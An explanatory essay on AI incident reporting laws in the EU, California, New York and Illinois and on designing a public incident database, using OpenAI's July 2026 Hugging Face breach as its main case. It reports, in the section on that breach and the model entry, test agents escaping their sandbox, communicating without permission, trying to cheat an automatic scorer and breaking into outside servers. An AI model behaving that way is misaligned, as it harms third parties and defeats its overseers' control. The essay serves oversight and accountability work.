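The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents, which the European Commission (2025) distinguishes in draft guidance. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must report to the Commission's AI Office. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

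Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Providers will have two to 15 days to report an incident to national authorities, depending on its type, according to the law firm Jones Walker. In July 2026, the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Many guides still give August 2026 as the starting date. The postponement covers the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date may not have moved, but it can have little effect until the definition applies.

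The July amendments also send some reports to the AI Office instead of national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says this applies to providers that the office alone supervises, such as a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model. Mengesha and colleagues point out that none of these bodies has a mandate to combine the reports or share them with the public.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the most powerful AI models, called "frontier" models. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The public can also report incidents. The form has fields for the date, the reasons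 the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally.

These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with legislators and the governor, but even those copies may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce an annual report of anonymised totals. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* (California Office of Emergency Services), the state's listing, names the Legislature as the recipient.

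The annual report could easily mislead people. So few companies build frontier models that readers will try to guess which one is behind each number. A total of zero would be even more misleading, because it could mean that no qualifying incident happened, that companies failed to report one, or that officials had not yet reviewed the reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local. The office should therefore publish how many reports it received, how many it has reviewed and how many fell below the threshold, and it should state the threshold beside the total.

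New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Mengesha and colleagues say the New York and California laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of companies, and do not require incidents to be disclosed publicly.

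Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the audits cover incident reporting, an auditor could compare a company's internal logs with what it told the state, which an editor working from news articles can't do.

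### Below California's threshold

The reporting laws had their first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

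The officials may well have read the law correctly, in which case it left out an event serious enough for the same state to sue over. California's attorney general filed a lawsuit in November, blaming the breach on OpenAI's lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself had asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

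A September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, uses the Hugging Face breach to argue that current laws do not reliably bring such incidents to light. The public learned of the year's main incidents from AI companies, their victims, independent researchers and government testers. OpenAI did notify the EU about the breach, but EU law does not require an independent outside investigation, and developers do not routinely have to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

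The threshold for reporting is also unclear in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article notes that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

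When disclosure is voluntary, the company can also decide how much outsiders investigate. OpenAI gave outside researchers access after the breach, but the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards, investigation and fixes had worked. Their report was still valuable, but a database entry should state those limits, because readers may otherwise assume the researchers looked into everything and found nothing else.

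GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the serious ones and rules on what data companies must preserve. These changes would fill gaps but also produce many more reports, so a state that lowers its reporting threshold should publish near misses separately and start a new trend line.

The defence of SB 53 is that it was meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy without imposing rules that would soon be outdated. But the report also says California still has to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If officials learn about serious incidents from a company's blog, the law is not gathering evidence as intended.

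### Why a careful company can look worse

Suppose two companies have equally popular products. Company A has 100 incidents in a year, monitors its systems closely and reports 80 of them. Company B has 200 incidents, barely monitors anything and reports 20. A looks four times as dangerous as B, although it had half as many incidents. If customers and journalists punish A, both companies learn to monitor less.

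In July 2026, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that the lack of disclosures from other companies did not mean they had had no failures. By early September, according to Mission Local, the public had also learned that Meta's AI had accessed outside systems without authorisation. Anyone who had ranked the companies by number of disclosures in July would have wrongly taken Meta's lack of disclosures as a sign of safety.

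Lawyers add to the reluctance. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company's honest written account of a harm is what an opposing lawyer would demand in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly two thousand other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could make products safer, but the public would learn nothing from it.

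Aviation deals with the fear of punishment by separating the people who receive reports from the people who impose penalties. American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power over their licences and removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The FAA generally agrees not to use these reports for enforcement unless they involve an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. According to Wei and Heim, the FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes of its own for different groups of aviation workers.

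England's National Health Service has long told the public that hospitals whose staff report more patient safety incidents, including harmless ones, usually have a better safety culture. This is sensible, because a ward that reports every wrong dose it catches is probably safer than one that never reports any. But a hospital can also have many reports because it has many accidents. Praising high counts without checking severity would reward a dangerous hospital, or one that submits hundreds of trivial reports.

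Neither model transfers perfectly to AI. Immunity for a pilot protects one person who could lose a career over a mistake, while the same immunity for an AI company would protect the organisation that chose to release the product and can fix it. An engineer at that company is much more like the pilot, so confidential reporting should start with staff.

Companies might still need some protection before they report candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes liability safe harbours, which would shield companies from legal claims arising from their participation. It also suggests that companies pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbours. A reasonable version would stop courts from using a report against the company if it was complete and filed promptly, but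 still let victims' lawyers demand the logs behind it. A company that concealed something would lose the protection.

Wei and Heim warn that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to someone who may fine them. The confidential channel should therefore be separate from the public database and ideally run by a different organisation. Its operator could publish anonymised lessons, along with the number of reports they came from. Leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute (2025) found its use unclear, and outsiders can't judge whether anyone learns from it.

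A public database can reduce the reputational harm companies face for reporting their own incidents. Each entry should say who discovered the incident and who disclosed it, with a visible label such as "found and reported by the company". These labels do not excuse the harm, but they let readers distinguish a company that found its own fault from one whose fault a newspaper exposed. Company pages should also describe how each company monitors its systems, and the database should not rank companies by raw incident counts.

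### How little company filings add

Companies listed in the United States already have to tell investors about important risks, so their filings might fill some of the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by combining incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. After removing duplicates and mere hazards, they had 9,001 incidents. For 1,901 of these, a company involved had filed suitable reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both before and after the incident.

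The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the filings' warnings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or fraud. They then checked whether the company had warned investors about the relevant type.

| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Both before the incident and afterwards | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only afterwards | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only before | 7 (0.4%) |
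| Neither before nor afterwards | 950 (50.0%) |

Even the first row contains little about actual incidents. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The study counts this case as covered because filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned about that type of risk, whether or not they mentioned the student. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

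The gaps also vary by type of incident. Filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as security flaws and false information, but for only about 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In one case missing from the filings, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. The law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A Turkish newspaper's lost readers may cost Alphabet very little, so leaving such harms out is not necessarily a violation.

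Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a company can lower its share by adding a general paragraph about AI agents, without admitting that an agent has already caused harm. The study also excludes private companies, and OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in it except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company. Filings are useful for checking what a company told investors, but they can't replace a record of incidents.

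### Victims, accused companies and attackers

Readers rarely need a victim's name to understand an incident. Editors should leave it out by default, even if newspapers have printed it, because a database makes an old story much easier to find. Removing the name may not be enough, since an age, a small town and an exact date can identify someone. Editors can give an age range and a region instead. They should never host sexual deepfakes or link directly to them, and entries about suicide should not describe the method.

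Victims and families should be able to correct an entry or ask for more details to be removed. Some will want the victim named, and editors can agree if they have informed consent from the victim or, after a death, the closest relatives. Consent should be easy to withdraw, but editors must warn people that copies may survive elsewhere. Editors can follow all of these rules and still name the company.

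A company should have a chance to reply before the database publishes a new allegation against it. SaferProducts.gov's waiting period is a good precedent, and ten working days would be reasonable for an incident that poses no continuing danger. If the claim is already public in a lawsuit or a major newspaper, editors can publish immediately and add the reply later. The reply should appear beside the allegation, at a similar length. A company's failure to answer should not delay the entry.

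Editors also need to consider defamation law, because in many countries a publisher can be liable for repeating someone else's false allegation. Adding "allegedly" does not necessarily help. Fair and accurate accounts of court proceedings usually have more protection. The rules vary, so a database needs legal advice for the places where it operates and where its main readers live. It should also keep the evidence behind each claim and correct mistakes quickly.

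A rich company can threaten a small nonprofit with a lawsuit that the nonprofit would win but could not afford to fight. Operators should arrange insurance or outside legal help before the first threat arrives. They should also publish a list of removal requests and their outcomes, unless a court forbids it or publication would expose a victim.

Some details could help an attacker repeat an incident. Software security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the technical details, and AI databases can adopt a similar limit. Until then, editors can publish which product is affected, what harm is possible and how users can protect themselves. If the flaw remains unfixed after 90 days, editors should ask an independent security expert whether publishing the details would help defenders more than attackers. If they extend the delay, they should set a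 new date.

The operators of a public database should withhold a detail only if it would identify a private person or materially help someone cause harm, or if the law requires it, and they should state which reason applies. They should not use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing details. California's annual report must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. These grounds are broad for a report that contains only anonymised totals.

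### Layered access

An operator can publish both a raw archive and a polished summary. The first page can show the summary, while the evidence behind it stays available.

| Layer | Who can see it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed summary | Everyone, on the first page | The undisputed facts, causality grade, severity, exposure and company's reply |
| Evidence | Everyone, by link or download | Source articles, court documents, company statements and submitted reports without private details, plus the entry's history |
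| Restricted records | Researchers who meet published conditions | Full chat logs, medical details and other private records |
| Sealed details | A few named editors | The identities of confidential reporters, and instructions for attacks that still work |

The best reason to put the summary first comes from the HPV vaccine experiment, in which reading raw VAERS reports made people less willing to get the vaccine. Nobody has tested whether a reviewed summary would prevent this. The case for the evidence layer is stronger, because outsiders could not correct the vaccine lot rankings without lot sizes or check NASA's survey without its data.

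Every downloaded row should include the causality grade, review status and type of entry, so that a journalist who opens only the spreadsheet will see them. Someone can still delete those columns and build a frightening website from the rest.

Researchers who request restricted records should have to state a clear question, store the records securely and promise not to identify anyone. They should not have to agree with the editors or get a company's approval for their findings. An outside panel can decide on applications and publish how many it refuses and why.

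### Could review become censorship?

One objection to layered access is that whoever writes the summary controls what most people learn. Even honest reviewers can misuse this power by delaying a report they believe will cause panic, or one about a company that funds them. Each delay can look reasonable, and outsiders may not notice how many there have been. NASA and the FAA had some good reasons for withholding data, but both withheld too much.

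This objection is a good reason to limit what reviewers can do. They should be able to label, summarise and grade a report, but not make it disappear without a trace. These rules would help:

- Every submission gets a public number on arrival, even if its contents are private or turn out to be spam.
- After 15 working days, an unreviewed report that meets the basic rules goes into the evidence layer, marked "not yet reviewed". Editors still remove private and dangerous details first.
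- A public log gives the reason for every rejection, restriction and removal.
- A different editor hears appeals from victims, reporters and companies.
- Each year, outsiders inspect a random sample of rejected and restricted reports and publish what they find.
- Totals include restricted incidents, so a reader can see how many are missing from the open files.

The deadline means that some false allegations will appear before anyone has assessed them. Editors can reduce the damage by asking search engines not to index unreviewed reports and by keeping them out of the headline totals. They should withhold a company's name when the only source is an anonymous, unsupported claim. That rule will sometimes protect a guilty company for a while, but without it a competitor could publish an invented accusation by filling in a form.

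Reviewers will still have considerable influence, since most visitors will never open the evidence layer. But if reviewers don't interpret the reports, someone else will, as activists and television hosts did when the government published VAERS reports with little interpretation. Layered access at least lets readers compare the reviewers' interpretation with the reports behind it, and a critic who thinks the reviewers have obscured a danger can point to the evidence.

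## Writing an entry, testing the site and correcting misuse

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test case for these rules because investigators have documented it in unusual detail, but no court has yet decided who is to blame. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. It gave a full account in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report.

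The best outside evidence is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 agents' logs. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add. The logs were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had.

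California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of deceiving the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

### A model entry

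| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | OpenAI Test Agents Broke Into Servers of AI Platform Hugging Face |
| Type | Incident |
| Dates | Breach: 11 to 13 July 2026, from OpenAI's technical report. First public report: 16 July. Entry created: 22 July |
| Summary | OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Some agents escaped the isolated test environment, communicated without permission and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test |
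| Established: access | Agents ran commands on dozens of servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Established: changes | Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets |
| Established: publication | Agents copied some private test data into a public dataset |
| Investigators' assessment | The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to METR |
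| Alleged | OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public (California lawsuit, pending) |
| Unresolved | Hugging Face was still checking on 16 July whether the breach had affected customer or partner data. Editors have asked for the result |
| AI involvement | Confirmed by OpenAI and by the agents' logs |
| Causality grade | Established: the logs show the agents carrying out the breach |
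| Actual severity | Health: none. Money: unknown. Privacy: minor or worse, because agents used people's credentials without permission |
| Harm to organisations | Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. Agents also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
| Reversible? | Partly. Hugging Face repaired its systems, but nobody can undo the copying |
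| Potential severity | Privacy: moderate or worse. Agents could have copied more private data if Hugging Face had not cut off their access |
| Exposure | Tens of thousands of agents launched, about 1,200 on an unauthorised message board, about 700 in the attack. Number of comparable tests: unknown; OpenAI holds the figure |
| Found and disclosed by | Hugging Face found and disclosed the breach. OpenAI identified and disclosed its own role |
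| Main sources | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR (using logs from OpenAI) and the lawsuit |
| Company response | OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", paused some training and extended its monitoring. It says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified |
| Related entries | Earlier agent activity from May; the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, to 19 July |

The line about editors asking for the result is invented, as is the revision history below, which shows when the evidence would have justified each change:

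| Date | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Entry created, with involvement "confirmed" and causality "not yet assessed" | Both companies had described the breach, but nobody had published detailed records |
| 27 August | Causality changed to "established"; number of agents added | OpenAI and METR had published their reports |
| 17 November | Lawsuit added as an allegation; grades unchanged | The lawsuit concerns responsibility, which the grades do not cover |

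The real entry is on the AI Incident Database's page *ExploitGym*, named after the test, and is titled "OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation". "Reportedly" is no longer necessary, since OpenAI admits the breach. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to make titles clear to a "cold reader" who has never heard of the people or places involved, and many such readers won't know what production infrastructure is.

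The database's editor inferred the date of 11 July from Hugging Face's remark that the intruders had been active over the weekend before its announcement. OpenAI's technical report later confirmed the date. The date in the entry should stay the same, but its basis should change from "inferred" to "documented".

The separate lines for access, changes and publication follow a suggestion by Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Without them, a reader who learns that agents "compromised" a site full of AI models may assume the models are now unsafe to download.

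Filling in the entry also exposed a gap in the severity levels proposed earlier, which describe harm to people. Most of the known damage here was to companies, so the entry needs an extra line for it. To rate potential severity, the editor imagines the same incident without whatever stopped the harm and changes nothing else. This excludes a scenario in which the agents poisoned thousands of popular models, because they would have needed a different aim to do that.

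### One incident, 700 agents

About 700 agents took part, but they all attacked one company, Hugging Face, over a few days and shared tools and discoveries on the same message board, which fits the rule for a coordinated campaign. If editors had opened an entry for each agent, this one intrusion would have increased the AI Incident Database's total of 1,828 incidents by 38%.

The later breach of OpenAI's own systems is harder to assign to an entry. It grew out of the same tests, but had a different victim and continued for six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. METR did not investigate it, so the evidence is weaker. A separate, linked entry seems better than one large entry with a single causality grade, though an editor could reasonably combine the two incidents.

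The number of agents is also a poor basis for a rate. The 700 agents that joined the attack were 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, and about 1.2% if it launched 60,000. But METR looked at the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% of them joined. The agents influenced one another, so these were not 700 independent failures. To estimate how often such tests lead to a breach, an analyst would need the number of comparable tests, including those that ended without one.

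These percentages don't apply to ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

### The same entry, written badly

Here is an invented bad version:

> **Rogue AI Swarm Hacks Startup in One of 81 Hidden Attacks.** In July 2026 OpenAI released an experimental AI that went rogue. Its 700 attacks, confirmed by 12 reports, were entirely foreseeable. The AI sacrificed its own members to reach its goal. Severity: 5 out of 5. AI attacks are surging.

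Several of these phrases resemble real coverage. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the idea of going rogue to OpenAI, but the sentence it quotes from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the breach a "significant security incident". "Rogue" suggests that the agents had turned against people, but they were mostly trying to cheat on a test. The breach was still serious, and some agents recognised that what they were doing was wrong.

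The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but that model was for internal use only. A correction that said no released model was involved would also be wrong, because about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

The word "sacrifice" comes from a heading in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), "They sacrificed their own". METR describes agents running experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information. This behaviour is strange and important, and an entry can describe it without suggesting that any agent was killed.

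A figure can change within a single web page. Jordan Mills's *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (2026) has "81 Hidden" in the page title, "80 Undisclosed" in the headline and "at least 80 undisclosed" in the summary. Bonta's statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), refers to "80 known incidents", including the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had announced that breach itself, so the 80 can't all have been undisclosed. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public log lists 28 incidents. If all 28 are among the 80, 52 were missing from the log.

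The other faults are simpler:

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "700 attacks" | Counts participants as incidents |
| "Confirmed by 12 reports" | Counts articles as independent evidence, although several may repeat the same company statement |
| "Entirely foreseeable" | Presents California's allegation as a finding |
| "5 out of 5" | Combines actual and potential harm in an undefined score |
| "Surging" | Claims a trend from one event |

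A bad entry can also be too reassuring, such as "A contained test had no impact on customer data." The test was not contained. The rest of the sentence resembles OpenAI's accurate statement that the breach had no impact on its own customers' data, but that statement does not cover Hugging Face's customers. The entry should specify whose data each statement covers.

### The search-results page

Many visitors will see a list of results before they see any entry. Suppose someone searches for "AI agent" and the database finds these invented totals:

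| At the top of the page | Example |
|---|---|
| Separate totals | 42 incidents, 6 near misses, 11 hazards, 3 aggregate claims |
| Severity | 4 serious or fatal, 29 less serious, 9 unknown |
| Causality | 12 established, 8 probable, 10 possible, 2 unlikely, 4 cannot be assessed, 6 not yet assessed |
| Exposure | Unknown for this search, because it combines different kinds of use |
| Completeness | 2 of the 42 incidents are restricted; recent months are provisional |

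The severity and causality rows cover only the 42 incidents. Below them, each result should show its title, event date, type, causality grade and worst known harm. Results should be sorted by event date by default, since sorting by severity would fill the first screen with the worst cases. Readers can still choose to sort by severity.

Field labels matter because readers will skim. In OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), the "severity" field contains "AI hazard", which is a type of entry, not a level of harm. Copying text can also remove its layout, so the AI Incident Database's listing for the Hugging Face breach can read "Incident 160412 Report", with incident number 1604 running into the count of 12 reports. Putting a full stop after the incident number and "12 reports" on a separate line would avoid this.

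### Text that travels with a figure

A warning on the home page does not help someone who sees only a screenshot, so the essential text has to be part of whatever people copy.

| What people copy | Text to attach |
|---|---|
| Chart | "Recorded incidents, not all incidents. AI use and reporting also changed. Latest three months incomplete. Data to 30 November 2026." |
| Download | In every row: type, causality grade, severity, review status, data date and "Counts are not rates" |
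| Link to an entry | "Breach established. Responsibility disputed in court. Updated 17 November 2026." |
| Link to a search | "42 recorded incidents. Exposure unknown. This number cannot show how risky AI agents are." |

The chart text should sit inside the image, close to the line or bars, because people often crop off a footer. The name of a downloaded file can also include a warning, such as "recorded-incidents-not-rates-2026-11-30". Editors need to check the link previews that messaging apps and social networks display, because the title may differ from the one on the page. Previews may also stay out of date after a correction, so they should include a date.

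The text should describe that figure's main weakness. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* notes beside its list that it leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. This is more useful than a general warning that data may be incomplete, because readers learn what is missing and that the omissions could make the list look too reassuring.

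The attached text mainly helps people who copy a figure in good faith, since anyone else can crop it out.

### A test before launch

Before launch, the operator should test the site by randomly assigning readers to one of two designs that contain the same facts. The plain design has a total, a single severity score and a warning on the home page, with the details one click away. The full design puts exposure, causality, severity and notes on the trend beside the figures. Invented products are best for the test, because readers may already have opinions about ChatGPT or Waymo.

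| Subject | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Agent A has 40 recorded incidents in 20 million tasks. Agent B has 10 in 1 million. Which has more per task? | B, with 10 per million against 2 |
| Cause | A death has the grade "possible". Has anyone established that AI caused it? | No |
| Severity | Of 50 incidents, 6 were serious or fatal and 9 have unknown severity. How many were serious or fatal? | Between 6 and 15 |
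| Trend | Entries doubled after editors added a new source. Did harm per use double? | Nobody can tell from this |

Some questions in the test need definite answers. If "nobody can tell" were always correct, a design that taught people to distrust every number would score best. Some test pages should therefore show a real danger, such as a harm rate that has doubled while the sources stayed the same, to check that readers notice it.

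Suppose 40% of readers misread the rate in the plain design, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 30%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real fall of that size four times out of five. The number of people needed for each design is:

**n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 356**

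The 0.35 is the average of the two misreading rates, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power. The test needs 712 people to finish it, or 356 for each design. If 10% drop out, the operator should recruit about 396 for each design.

That calculation covers one main question, which the team has to choose in advance. If the team wants to claim success on any of the four questions, it should use a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% threshold by four raises the requirement to about 506 people per design. Smaller improvements take many more people to detect, about 1,471 per design for a fall from 40% to 35%.

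The 40% is only a guess. A pilot with 100 readers would estimate it to within about ten percentage points.

The team should also measure false reassurance, the share of people who miss a real danger. With 356 people per design, a rise in that share from 20% to 25% would be statistically significant only about a third of the time, so finding no significant increase would be weak evidence that the new design is safe. The team should publish the range of plausible effects and recruit more people if that range includes a rise the team would consider unacceptable.

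Multiple-choice questions can't show what people will do with a figure, so a smaller group of journalists should write a headline from each design. Reviewers should grade the headlines without knowing which design each came from. Another group should see only a cropped chart, to test the attached text directly.

### After launch

Once a week, someone should search for new uses of the database's name and its most quoted figures, including in other languages. They should record what each writer claimed, whether it was accurate and, if not, whether the mistake made AI look more or less dangerous. If many people make the same mistake, editors should change the page as well as write to the people who misquoted it.

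Quick answers matter because people can act on an early account within days. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example. OpenAI had admitted its role two days earlier. The bill's sponsors may have understood the breach well, but a database that takes a month to answer questions would not help their staff. Editors should aim to answer journalists and lawmakers the same working day, even if the answer is "we don't know yet".

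Editors who request a correction should include a replacement sentence. For the Pennsylvania announcement, they could suggest: "OpenAI was testing an unreleased experimental model along with a model that was already public." They should correct false reassurances as readily as exaggerations.

The database will also contain mistakes. An early account of the breach had to be corrected over the role of Modal, the cloud company. Fortune (2026) quotes the corrected version as saying that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way". One of Modal's customers had left an application exposed. A database entry that named Modal as a victim would have needed the same correction.

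Editors should record each correction in a public log, with the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason. For a serious mistake, they should also put a note at the top of the entry and contact anyone they know to have used the wrong figure. Downloads need a list of changes, since Atherton and McGregor warn that an exported copy can lag behind the live site.

### Explaining a surge

When reports arrive much faster than usual, the operator should publish an explanation before other people supply one. A reasonable trigger would be a week with more than twice as many reports as the median weekly count for the previous eight weeks, with a minimum number so that a rise from one report to three doesn't count. The explanation should appear beside every affected chart within two working days.

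The autumn of 2026 would have been a good time to test the site. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September while introducing a new internal reporting process. OpenAI also planned to track model misalignment regularly, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

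OpenAI had not previously disclosed that agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki, dating back to mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. A database whose maintainers learned of the edits months later could have shown a jump in autumn for activity that began in spring.

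With invented counts, the explanation might read:

> We added 14 incidents involving OpenAI agents in September, up from 3 in August. OpenAI introduced a new reporting process that month, and 9 of the 14 happened before August. The other 5 could reflect more misbehaviour, more use or closer monitoring. We have asked OpenAI how many agents it was running.

The editors should check when the incidents happened before they write this explanation. If most of the incidents are recent, the sources have not changed, and use has been steady, the editors should say that the danger may well have increased. They should update the explanation when they get the missing figures, and keep the first version in the log so that readers can see whether it was right.
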